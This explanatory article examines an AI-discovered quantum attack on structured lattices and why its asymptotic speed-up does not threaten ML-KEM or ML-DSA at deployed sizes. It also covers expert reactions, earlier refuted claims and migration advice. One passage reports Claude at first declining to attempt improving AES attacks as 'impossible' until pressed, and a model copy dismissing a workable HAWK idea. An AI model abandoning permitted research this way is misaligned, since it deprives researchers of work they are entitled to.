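It is tempting to put the numbers for ML-KEM into the attack's running time, n^(poly(k) · log n), and read off an answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | In ML-KEM-512 |
|---|---|---|
| n | the degree, which is the size of each block | 256 |
| k | the rank, which is the number of blocks | 2 |
| log n | with base 2, how many times you can halve n before reaching 1 | 8 |
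| poly(k) | some polynomial in the rank, which CIRG did not spell out | unknown |

The formula is n raised to the power of poly(k) times log n. For a fixed rank, CIRG shortens it to n^O(log n), where O means "at most some constant times" and the constant is left unspecified.

Ignoring poly(k) and putting n = 256 into n^(log n) gives 256^8, or 2^64. That is 2^79 times less than the minimum for category 1, and the world's bitcoin miners together compute more than 2^64 hashes every second. If the attack really took only 2^64 steps, anyone with a good quantum computer could break ML-KEM.

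But the calculation is meaningless, and the logarithm alone is enough to show it, because the formula doesn't specify a base. With base 2 the answer is 2^64. With natural logarithms, which mathematicians often prefer, log 256 is about 5.5 and the answer drops to 2^44. With base 10 it is only 2^19, or roughly 600,000 steps, which a cheap phone could do in an instant. All three are equally legitimate, because changing the base only multiplies the logarithm by a constant, and asymptotic formulas ignore constants. This does no harm when comparing growth rates, but at one particular size the ignored constant is in the exponent and can make an impossible computation look trivial.

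The polynomial factors that the formula omits can be large. An ML-KEM-512 public key is 6,400 bits long. In an invented example, an omitted factor equal to the tenth power of that length would be about 2^126. A mathematician could properly leave out such a factor when describing growth, but anyone estimating how much computation an attack needs would have to include it.

The formula also has no term for the modulus or the size of the errors, though Ryan points out that both matter. It gives the same result for ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-44 because both have degree 256 and rank 4, even though ML-DSA's modulus is about 2,500 times larger.

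The bare expression n^(log n) equals 2^64 at n = 256, but CIRG puts the attack's true exponent well above 1,000. The rank, the constants and the omitted factors must together account for the difference, which is a factor of more than 2^936. CIRG did not publish a breakdown of how much comes from each.

### An invented example

Two invented algorithms, unrelated to any real attack, show how much a single constant can matter. The exponential one takes 2^n steps, and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)^2) steps.

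| n | Exponent, exponential algorithm | Exponent, quasi-polynomial algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 512 | 512 | 1,620 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,420 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,880 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 5,120 |

At n = 256 the quasi-polynomial algorithm is slower than its rival by a factor of 2^1024. It overtakes the rival at about n = 2,565 and is far faster by n = 65,536, and its lead keeps growing without limit. A theorem about growth describes the large values of n at the bottom of the table, so it does not imply a faster attack on a key of size 256, which is in the top row.

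The constant 20 determines where the crossover happens. If it were 1, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would have an exponent of 64 at n = 256 and would be much faster. If it were 4, both algorithms would have an exponent of 256 at that size. All three versions grow as n^O(log n), so someone who knew only the growth rate couldn't tell them apart.

There is a similar gap for real attacks. For the best earlier attack on Kyber, the designers' simplified measure is about eight billion times lower than their detailed count.

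### Raising the rank instead of the degree

The comparison so far has been at a single size. Making a scheme bigger gives the attack an advantage only if designers enlarge the blocks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA grow by adding blocks instead, so the attack gains no such advantage as they get bigger.

The invented example can include this if the exponential algorithm takes 2^(nk/2) steps, which depends only on the total size n × k, and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2^(5k^2(log n)^2) steps. At rank k = 2, these are the two algorithms from the previous table.

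| Design | n | k | Total size | Exponent, exponential | Exponent, quasi-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 256 | 2 | 512 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Twice the rank | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 512 | 5,120 |
| Twice the degree | 512 | 2 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,620 |
| 16 times the rank | 256 | 32 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 327,680 |
| 16 times the degree | 4,096 | 2 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,880 |

Enlarging a scheme by raising either the degree or the rank gives the same benefit against the exponential algorithm. Against the quasi-polynomial algorithm, raising the rank helps far more. Multiplying the degree by 16 raises that algorithm's exponent only from 1,280 to 2,880, so it becomes the better attack. Multiplying the rank by 16 instead raises the exponent above 300,000, making the algorithm even less competitive with the exponential one.

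Some of this carries over to the real attack, although the polynomial 5k^2 is invented. With n fixed at 256, log n is always 8, so only poly(k) changes. If that polynomial grows at least as fast as k, the running time in the published formula is at least exponential in the rank, as it is for older attacks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA grow only by increasing the rank, so in that case the theorem gives an attacker no better growth rate than before. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 doubles the rank, and nothing in the theorem suggests that this adds less security than users expected.

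This protection is partly luck, because the designers fixed the degree for programmers' convenience and could not have had this attack in mind. It also depends on how steeply the required computation rises with rank in the best known algorithm, and the theorem describes only the algorithm Claude found.

FN-DSA, the signature scheme that Ryan wants cryptographers to reassess along with the other two, has less of this protection. Its larger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024, which is the kind of growth the theorem concerns. Ryan still considers 1,024 much smaller than the extremely large degrees at which the attack would be worthwhile, and he doesn't regard FN-DSA as broken. But CIRG's figure of 2^1000 operations is for ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, and the panel gave no corresponding number for FN-DSA.

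## Why the result still lowered confidence in structured lattices

Hardly anyone who worried about Claude's result disputed these numbers. Page (2026), in *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*, described the discovery as a challenge to the foundations of post-quantum cryptography but assured readers that their data is still safe. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also covered specialists' unease. The worry is about the reasons people had for trusting structured lattices, not just the amount of computation any one attack requires.

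Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its own "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. The company still counts both among the strongest public-key algorithms available, according to 每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, a Chinese commentary that the news site Huxiu republished. The two statements are compatible because the ranking concerns attacks that exist now, while the lowered confidence concerns attacks that someone may find in the decades ahead.

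### What the designers assumed about structure

Kyber's designers estimated the difficulty of Module-LWE as if it were plain learning with errors, because the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice".

Five months before Claude's result, D. J. Bernstein quoted this passage in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, to argue that people relied on it too heavily. He also pointed to a February 2026 paper, *On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, which reports saving a few bits against ML-KEM by using the structure. Bernstein helped design several of Kyber's competitors, so he isn't a neutral critic, but his description of the assumption is accurate.

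The estimate assumes only that the structure is useless to an attacker at degree 256. Cryptographers believed this partly because people had looked for a good structural attack at such sizes and found very little, and partly because they thought this kind of structure gave an attacker little help at any size, even with a quantum computer.

The theorem refutes the broader belief, because the structure helps a quantum computer a great deal at very large degrees. The narrower assumption about degree 256 may well be correct, but the general argument for it no longer holds, so it now depends on evidence about particular sizes and constants.

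### Why designers care about growth rates

Designers use growth rates to judge how much to enlarge a scheme when they want more security. The table shows the degree needed to resist each of two made-up attacks, one exponential and one quasi-polynomial.

| Steps the attacker should need | Degree needed if the attack takes 2^(n/2) steps | Degree needed if it takes 2^((log₂ n)^2) steps |
|---|---|---|
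| 2^128 | 256 | about 2,500 |
| 2^256 | 512 | 65,536 |
| 2^512 | 1,024 | about 6.5 million |

Doubling the exponent means doubling the degree if the attack is exponential. If the attack is quasi-polynomial, the first doubling of the exponent multiplies the degree by about 26 and the second by about 99. Realistic constants would change every entry in the last column, but each doubling would still multiply the degree by more than the one before. Cryptographers therefore regard a problem with a quasi-polynomial attack as a poor foundation for encryption, even though such an attack is slower than a polynomial one.

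CIRG drew the same lesson for versions of the standards with larger blocks, whose security against quantum computers would increase "much more slowly than previously believed".

### Aaronson's post and his update

On 30 November, before the papers were out, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He was working from the title and what he had heard, and said he was assuming the result was correct.

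In his post, Aaronson called the result "*not* an imminent danger to current encryption". But he took limited comfort from the attack's large constants, because "constants can be and very often are improved!"

Around the time NIST chose its schemes in 2022, he had already asked people "why dance on the ledge?" He wanted to know why they wouldn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured lattice, which would be less likely to be vulnerable to a clever algorithm. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

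The practical advantage of structured lattices is smaller keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest version, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512, and a browser sends a fresh key with most new connections. Whether the larger keys were justified depended on how likely a structural attack seemed. The theorem makes Aaronson's side of that argument look better than it did in 2022, although NIST's choice has not yet harmed anyone.

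Aaronson added an update after Anthropic released the papers late on 30 November, and Tsai had copied it by 3 December. The update describes the attack as having "a much better scaling with n than was previously known or expected" and says the effect on encryption "might **strongly** depend on whether or not the rank dependence can be improved" (emphasis in the original).

The update matters much more for Module-LWE than for Ring-LWE. Ring-LWE always has rank one, so Aaronson's original sentence holds for the versions of the problem that the theorem covers. For Module-LWE, it holds if the rank stays fixed while the degree grows, but the standards keep the degree fixed and increase the rank. His first post was therefore about right for the problem as theorists usually study it, but too broad for the standards.

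### A guarantee with a weaker premise

Theorists had another reason to like lattices. Encryption schemes use randomly generated keys, and a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in random ones. For learning with errors, a proof called a worst-case-to-average-case reduction shows that anyone who could solve random instances could also solve certain problems on every lattice, including the most difficult.

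Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev published a proof of this type for Ring-LWE in 2012. As Bernstein recounts, they claimed "very strong hardness guarantees", assuming that worst-case problems are hard on ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank one. Later attacks made that assumption look doubtful for some ideal lattices, and Kyber's designers moved to higher ranks, where a similar proof applies. Bernstein asked in June whether higher ranks would keep resisting such attacks or whether this barrier would be broken, as earlier ones had been.

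It did not hold for a quantum attacker at very large degrees and a small fixed rank. 每日天使 lists finding approximately shortest vectors in such lattices among the problems solvable in quasi-polynomial time. The reductions are still valid, but a proof that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving another problem gives less assurance when that problem turns out to be easier than thought.

Users probably lost nothing at the lattice sizes they use, because the guarantee never covered those sizes. In 2023, Joel Gärtner tried to work out how large a lattice must be for a complete proof of this kind to be useful, in the simpler unstructured setting of FrodoKEM. By Bernstein's account, he could not get the dimension down to 10,000, and the largest in ML-KEM is 1,024. Bernstein cited this to show that ML-KEM's users had never had the guarantee, which also means that Claude's result could not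 remove it. The result instead weakened the theoretical case for building on structured lattices at all.

### Growth and cost point in different directions

Peikert, who helped write the 2012 proof, is now a member of CIRG and has published his own commentary on the attack. 每日天使 paraphrases him as saying that the gap between the asymptotic and concrete pictures is unsettling and largely new territory for cryptography.

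An attack's growth rate and the computation it needs at practical key sizes usually agree well enough to guide a response. Shor's algorithm beats ordinary attacks on RSA as keys grow, and on a suitable machine it would also beat them at the key lengths people use, so the remedy is to replace RSA. Most improvements to lattice attacks have removed a few bits of security at practical sizes without changing the exponential growth, and designers can respond with somewhat larger parameters. Claude's attack has a growth rate that would normally lead cryptographers to replace the schemes, but it needs too much computation at practical sizes to require any action. Cryptographers have little experience with which to judge whether the growth rate or the computation needed at practical sizes is the better guide to the next 20 years.

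Ryan's answer to whether the result breaks the standards was "Not yet". He thought the schemes still had solid foundations, but wrote that the standards' key strengths "should be reassessed in light of the new results" and that cryptographers worry about what an improved attack might do. A reassessment could leave the key strengths unchanged, but the theorem means somebody has to check whether treating Module-LWE as plain learning with errors is still justified.

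### The case for hash functions

Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) brought the worry to a wider audience on 4 December in a *Newsweek* essay, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* He agrees that there is no immediate threat, but he worries that the points of a lattice form patterns and that AI is "exceptionally good at spotting patterns". He sees hash functions as a less patterned alternative and wants systems that can switch between lattices and hashes, though he doesn't suggest abandoning lattices overnight.

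Ben-Sasson has a business interest in the answer. He co-invented STARKs, a way of proving that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and runs StarkWare, a company built around them. STARKs rely on hash functions.

His case for variety is sound, and CIRG makes it too, but his argument about patterns is weaker. Every lattice is a regular grid, including the unstructured ones, against which Claude found no better attack. The speed-up comes from the additional algebraic symmetry of structured lattices, so it is little evidence of how AI will fare against patterns in general. Hash functions also can't replace ML-KEM, because nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from them alone, though they make good signatures and could replace ML-DSA in many places.

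The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reached a view close to Ben-Sasson's despite having the opposite commercial interest, a stake in a lattice-based version of a proof system called Jolt. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026), the firm left its security estimates for Jolt, ML-KEM and ML-DSA unchanged but saw longer-term questions for module lattices. Its view isn't fully independent of the panel's, however, since CIRG lists Justin Thaler of Georgetown University and Andreessen Horowitz as a member.

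### Better news for unstructured lattices

Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the kind of guarantee that the attack weakened, but for lattices without blocks. One shows that a quantum computer that could solve plain learning with errors could also find approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Another proves that, when the noise is small, learning with errors and a standard short-vector problem are equally hard for quantum computers, up to the losses such proofs allow. The third constructs public-key encryption whose security follows from how hard it is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of roughly n, and its proof involves no quantum computation.

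Before Anthropic released these three papers, Aaronson wrote that he expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. But the papers are also about growth rates, so anyone who dismisses the attack because a growth rate need not mean anything at a degree of 256 can't treat them as strong evidence about a FrodoKEM key. Unstructured lattices also carry risk. Bernstein points out that general lattice attacks, which work with or without blocks, have kept improving, including twice in late 2025.

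### Where people actually disagree

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) said that the attacks need machines that don't exist and "runtimes longer than the life of the galaxy". Aaronson also thought the attack impractical, but he wrote that the schemes weren't really post-quantum. Much of the difference comes from their audiences. Cloudflare was reassuring people who run websites about their data and connections today, while Aaronson was addressing people choosing what to build on for the next generation.

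The underlying disagreement is about how often an advantage at enormous sizes turns into one at practical sizes. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that a year ago two cryptographers both gave a 10 per cent chance that structure greatly helps a quantum attacker at very large degrees. One thinks that such an advantage, if it exists, has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a break of ML-KEM within 20 years. The other puts that chance at 1 per cent. Their estimates of the overall risk from this source are then 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

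The theorem turns the 10 per cent into a certainty, so the two cryptographers' estimates rise tenfold, to 20 per cent and 1 per cent, even though nobody has broken anything. The first cryptographer would probably want to start moving long-lived secrets to something else, while the second could reasonably leave them where they are.

Aaronson's remark about constants suggests an estimate closer to the first cryptographer's. Galbraith, who called the result over-hyped, would presumably give a lower one. Anthropic's failure to turn the attack into a practical threat and the fixed degree of 256 are both reasons to lower the estimate. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, which is a reason to raise it, though even a large improvement might not affect the standards.

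## What is unknown about the attack's cost, and whether it could fall

CIRG's statement doesn't give the number of operations the attack now takes or the reason that number is so high. Knowing both could narrow cryptographers' disagreement about the attack's future. Without them, the same evidence can support both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

### What CIRG did not publish

CIRG did not publish an estimate of how many quantum operations the attack needs, only that the number far exceeds 2^1000. It could be 2^1100 or 2^10000. This uncertainty doesn't affect anyone choosing encryption today, but it makes research progress hard to measure. If a later paper reduced the number by a factor of 2^500, it would close about half the gap in the exponent between this attack and the older ones if the starting point were 2^1100, but only about a twentieth if it were 2^10000.

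The group had AI models help optimise the attack before making its estimate, so the figure already reflects one attempt to improve it. In its statement, the group doesn't name the models, say how much they improved the attack or describe how members checked the result. If the models included Claude, the estimate would be less independent of Anthropic than the group's membership suggests.

Lean can't fill this gap. 每日天使 counts 132 machine-checked theorems in the four papers, which run to 541 pages, but CIRG made its cost estimate separately. People have to check that estimate themselves, which can be slow. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that an earlier model found on a weakened version of the AES cipher, with 7 of its 10 rounds. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was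 correct. CIRG's members are cryptographers and those researchers were not, but CIRG had only two weeks and far more to read.

Errors in the estimate probably wouldn't overturn the group's conclusion, but they would matter to anyone using the estimate as a baseline to measure later improvements.

### The size of the machine

CIRG did not say how many qubits the attack would need. 每日天使's commentary says that attacking ML-KEM-512 would take billions of logical qubits, which are reliable qubits built by combining many unreliable physical ones. The commentary lists Anthropic's papers and code and Chris Peikert's explanation among its sources, so the figure may come from one of them, but it is best treated as provisional.

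If a billion qubits is the right figure, NPR's 2^1000 was far too high, since a billion is only about 2^30. But Claude's attack would still require too many operations to be practical, so news of a very large quantum computer would be little evidence that the attack was closer to use.

### Whether the cost must rise so steeply with rank

Aaronson's update singled out the attack's dependence on rank as the thing to watch, and 每日天使 agrees. The steep rise in cost as designers add blocks may come from the difficulty of the problem itself, or it may only be a limitation of the first algorithm anyone found.

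The larger parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA will keep their advantage over the smaller ones if the difficulty is real, but they could lose some of it against a quantum attacker if a better algorithm removes most of that difficulty.

Even if the attack's cost grew more slowly with rank, the attack might remain useless in practice. CIRG didn't publish how much of the cost at degree 256 comes from the rank, so outsiders can't tell from its statement how much such an improvement would help.

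### Schemes outside the estimate

CIRG left open whether improvements to the attack might affect "other practical structured-lattice systems". Neither CIRG nor Ryan estimated how much computation an attack on FN-DSA would take, though Ryan wants FN-DSA's key strengths reassessed. He has seen FN-DSA and ML-DSA in fewer protocols than ML-KEM, partly because signatures are less urgent to replace, since forging one in 20 years can't compromise a login that happened today.

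The question is harder for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could, for example, have a cloud company calculate statistics on patient records that the company cannot read. Many of these systems use Ring-LWE, which has rank one, with degrees from a few thousand to tens of thousands. They lack the partial protection that ML-KEM and ML-DSA get from keeping the degree at 256 and adding blocks.

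Ryan describes the degrees at which the attack becomes worthwhile as "extremely large", which could mean more or less than 32,768, a degree used in homomorphic encryption. It is therefore unclear whether the attack threatens such systems, and CIRG's statement gives no figure for them. Patient records can stay sensitive for a lifetime, so this gap seems more pressing than uncertainty about the exact cost of attacking ML-KEM-512.

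### An expected improvement and a failed attempt

CIRG's expectation that someone will soon improve the attack may seem to conflict with Anthropic's failure to turn it into a practical threat.

Accounts differ on Anthropic's attempt to extend the method. Anthropic found no extension, but that does not show that nobody can find one. Tsai quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which cites the BBC as reporting that the method "could not be extended into a practical threat". A reader could take that wording to mean that nobody can extend it.

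The weaker claim is compatible with what CIRG expects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone reduced the operations needed to attack ML-KEM-512 from 2^5,000 to 2^2,000. Specialists would rightly call this a huge improvement, even though ML-KEM's users would be as safe as before.

There are good reasons to expect some improvement in the attack. Until 30 November, only Anthropic and the people it had briefed could study it in full, and now anyone can. Trying ideas has also become cheap. Anthropic said each of its two main cryptographic discoveries in July cost about $100,000 in computing, less than many universities spend on a researcher in a year. But Anthropic had the same tools and a head start and did not find a practical version, which is some evidence that one is not easy to find.

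### How much a failed search proves

Anthropic's account of its July work shows why this evidence is limited. When a researcher first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, Claude would not try because it considered progress impossible, and it reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then reorganised its search and, after a few more messages over several days, found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

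Similarly, two copies of the model looked into the same idea about HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. If Anthropic had run only the first copy, it could have honestly reported that the idea led nowhere.

Failing to find a practical version of the attack is stronger evidence that none exists if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a practical version exists. If Anthropic's search had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the failure should lower the cryptographer's estimate to about 1 per cent. If the search had only a 30 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 7 per cent.

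CIRG didn't say in its statement how long Anthropic spent on the search, which could have been a weekend or months. The search's failure is also evidence only about the models Anthropic had in November. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws experts had missed. A search that fails in 2026 may therefore succeed in 2028 without any new human insight.

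### Earlier attacks on post-quantum schemes

People have announced attacks on post-quantum cryptography before. Some were real and some were mistaken.

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An ordinary computer can break SIKE, a candidate for standardisation | Correct, and a complete break |
| April 2024 | Yilei Chen: a quantum computer can solve learning with errors in polynomial time | Chen withdrew the claim after eight days |
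| May 2026 | Ming-Xing Luo: a quantum computer can solve ML-KEM's underlying problem in polynomial time | Critics reported basic errors |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: HAWK's keys are effectively half as long as its designers thought | Correct, and the designers withdrew HAWK |
| July–August 2026 | Daniel Simon: a quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem linked to lattices | Three researchers refuted it within weeks |

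In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), Chen claimed that his method would solve certain short-vector problems on all lattices, including those without blocks. In that respect, his claim was broader than Claude's theorem. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called it a "bombshell" in *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024), but said he was no expert in the area. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick then independently found the same error on the same day. Chen acknowledged that he didn't know how to fix it and that the main claim no longer held.

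Luo (2026) announced an attack on ML-KEM itself in *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)*. The paper is 24 pages long, and Luo tells readers to read its three predecessors first, which probably slowed the checking. Critics objected that the method appeared to give the same output for two keys with the same public array of coefficients but different secrets, which would mean it can't recover the secret. They left the final verdict to lattice specialists. CIRG later described the best earlier attacks on the standards as far beyond practical reach, which suggests it had not accepted Luo's result.

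Simon's claim attracted attention partly because he was a pioneer of quantum algorithms. Keyfactor, which sells software for managing digital certificates, dates his preliminary draft to 31 July. If correct, the result would have undermined confidence in lattice cryptography generally. About two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution. This was more damaging than Chen's error, because a bug might be fixed. fprox later added "(update: No!)" to the headline of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

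The successful attacks were easier to check because they ran on ordinary computers. SIKE, which relied on maps between elliptic curves rather than on lattices, had survived several years of public review before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. HAWK had survived two rounds of review over two years before an earlier Claude model found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic released code that demonstrates the HAWK attack.

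### What the record is worth

Claude's theorem has a computer-checked proof, which the three mistaken claims by Chen, Luo and Simon lacked, so their mistakes are no longer a reason to doubt it. Before anyone had checked the proof, it would have been reasonable to suspect that Claude's result was mistaken too. When Chen's paper came out, Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, gave the general reason for caution, which was that nobody could run the algorithm to see whether it worked.

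Somebody will probably announce an improved version of the attack that is said to make ML-KEM practical to break. If the announcement comes without a computer-checked proof, as the earlier claims did and Claude's theorem did not, readers would do well to wait a few weeks for specialists to look for errors. Even a checked proof would not show that ML-KEM is practical to break if it covered only the growth rate of the attack's cost.

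The two successful attacks are a better guide to how quickly a scheme can lose security. HAWK is the closer comparison because, like ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it uses structured lattices. For HAWK-256, its smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This made HAWK-256 breakable, although Anthropic says that attacking the larger keys is still impractical. Writing the next day in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green noted that HAWK was a proposal, not a standard.

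The attack on HAWK shows that algebraic structure can help an attacker at sizes proposed for real use, not only in gigantic lattices. But Anthropic says the method is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. A saving as large as the one against HAWK would also do little for the new attack.

Only a collapse like SIKE's would lower the cost enough to threaten ML-KEM. A new idea broke that scheme, rather than years of small savings, so the enormous cost of the best attack published before then gave little assurance that SIKE was safe. ML-KEM's margin of hundreds of powers of two protects it well against refinements of Claude's method, but not against a different method that starts from a much lower cost.

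None of these five cases involved a correct attack that at first needed far too much computation to be practical and later became practical. We therefore can't use them to estimate how likely that is, which is what cryptographers most want to know. They do show that experts sometimes miss serious flaws for years and that most sensational claims about lattices have been wrong, but both were already true before Claude's result.

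### Attacks that need no quantum computer

The attacks on structured lattices that CIRG mentioned in a footnote run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the company announced on 26 October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI published both the paper and a Lean version of the proof.

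CIRG didn't name the attacks it had in mind. One paper that fits the description, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), is dated 21 November, nine days before Anthropic's release. It lists its author as ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart", a well-known cryptographer. The paper assumes a theorem from recent preprints about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and derives an attack on certain forms of Ring-LWE, then extends it to other versions of learning with errors.

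In its basic case, the attack divides the exponent of an exponential running time by the square root of a logarithm. This divisor grows slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 4.5 when the quantity inside the logarithm is a million and about 6.3 when it is a trillion. The formula also leaves out constants, which are enormous here.

OpenAI's algorithm solves logic puzzles whose variables can each be true or false. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out that the version achieving the main theorem's running time tries every combination of values unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so in practice the algorithm is no improvement over trying every combination.

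Smart's paper inherits this problem. It says that "astronomical" thresholds rule out any concrete size at which the attack would overtake existing ones, and it claims no practical attack. These results are therefore even further from threatening a real key than the growth rate alone might suggest.

The new classical attacks still matter for the theoretical case against structured lattices. Without them, someone could say that structured lattices were weaker only against an attacker with a quantum computer. Attacks on ordinary computers now have a better growth rate too, though the improvement is far less impressive. The extensions in Smart's paper also cover general lattice problems, so at least some of this advantage may not depend on the block structure. That makes the classical attacks less certain as further proof that structure is dangerous.

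### Findings that would change the assessment

The clearest reason to change the assessment would be a published operation count, with all constants included, showing that some version of Claude's attack needs fewer operations to break ML-KEM-512 than the older attacks. That version would be the best attack on the standard, and anyone could check the arithmetic. Whether it also broke NIST's security claim would depend on how many fewer operations it needed.

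The older attacks have also come to need less computation. Some recent estimates put them below NIST's thresholds, by a factor of 2^3.5 for ML-KEM-512 and about 2^12 for the two larger parameter sets, although the uncertainty in such estimates can exceed a factor of 2^10. A modest improvement in the older attacks could therefore make ML-KEM lose its security category long before anyone made Claude's attack useful, so both need watching.

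An attack whose cost grew much more slowly with rank would be worrying even if it were still impractical, because it would weaken the argument that the standards are protected by increasing rank rather than degree. Cryptographers would then have more reason to move long-lived secrets to other schemes. They would also have reason to act, at least in homomorphic encryption, if a careful estimate showed that such encryption was weaker than its designers had promised.

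It would be reassuring if someone proved that no refinement could make this kind of attack practical at degree 256. This would not prove ML-KEM secure against every attack, but it would remove the worry that Claude's theorem raised. A detailed account of Anthropic's failed attempt would help less, though it would let others judge whether the search was thorough. It would help more if several independent teams tried and failed over a few years.

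A dangerous improvement might not appear in a public paper. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced other cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December. If a laboratory found a practical attack on ML-KEM, the first public sign might be a sudden change in official advice. The absence of a published attack is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of safety than when most researchers announced their results as soon as they could.

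## What users and standards bodies were advised to do

Official advice changed in the week after Anthropic's release, but it did not discourage the use of ML-KEM. CIRG told organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, and three days later NIST (2026) urged them to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Although experts had just come to trust the post-quantum standards less, an organisation that puts off adopting ML-KEM usually keeps using RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

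### Quantum attacks on RSA

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need about 20 million physical qubits to break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common key length. Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million in 2025. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) attributes the drop to approximate arithmetic and better error correction, and adds that the lower estimate assumes hardware on which about one operation in a thousand fails. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but it requires links between distant qubits, which are hard to build on some hardware.

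Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits, so a machine of the required size is still a long way off. But better methods alone cut estimates of that size by a factor of about 200 in seven years.

Gidney's 2025 method for breaking RSA would take several billion (about 2^33) of the most resource-intensive kind of quantum operation and would finish in under a week. Claude's attack on ML-KEM-512 would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Anyone who switches from RSA to ML-KEM therefore replaces a scheme that a large quantum computer would certainly break with one that it would break only if somebody found a much better attack.

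### Data that attackers record now

Switching just before a large quantum computer arrives would not protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded. Woollacott (2026), in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, calls such recording a leading concern for security agencies. Waiting is less risky for signatures, which organisations could replace nearly that late.

Anyone with storage and access to a point on the network where traffic passes can record it, even without any skill in codebreaking. Mothukuri and Parizi describe a routing error in June 2019 at a Swiss data-centre company that diverted traffic for several large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. Such errors can be accidental, but they give whoever runs the receiving network a chance to copy the diverted traffic.

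Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, and replacing its encryption will take four. If it starts now, it will send its last record under the old encryption in 2030, and that record must stay secret until 2050. A quantum computer built before then would expose it. If the hospital started two years later, it would send two more years of records under the old encryption, and no later upgrade could protect them.

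Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. In a 2024 survey that Mothukuri and Parizi cite, 47 quantum computing experts gave it a 34 per cent chance by 2034, double the figure from two years earlier. Experts in this field have often been too optimistic. Still, a hospital that must keep data secret for 20 years has reason for concern even if the machine is not near, and it would find even a one-in-three chance within eight years hard to ignore.

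### How far the switch has gone

The 70 per cent figure Martin reported for Cloudflare's traffic suggests that web browsers have moved quickly. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM. So does OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The messaging services Signal and iMessage use it too.

The Cloudflare figure covers browser connections to one company's network. It doesn't count traffic between a bank's internal servers or from factory equipment that nobody has updated in ten years. It also covers only how the two sides agree on a key. Websites still mostly prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, though Ryan notes that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

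### Choosing the highest security level

CIRG advised anyone adopting the standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It didn't give a reason, but a higher level leaves a larger margin if attacks improve. That margin matters for the older lattice attacks, which recent estimates already put close to NIST's thresholds. A higher level also makes Claude's attack harder, because both standards reach higher levels by raising the rank.

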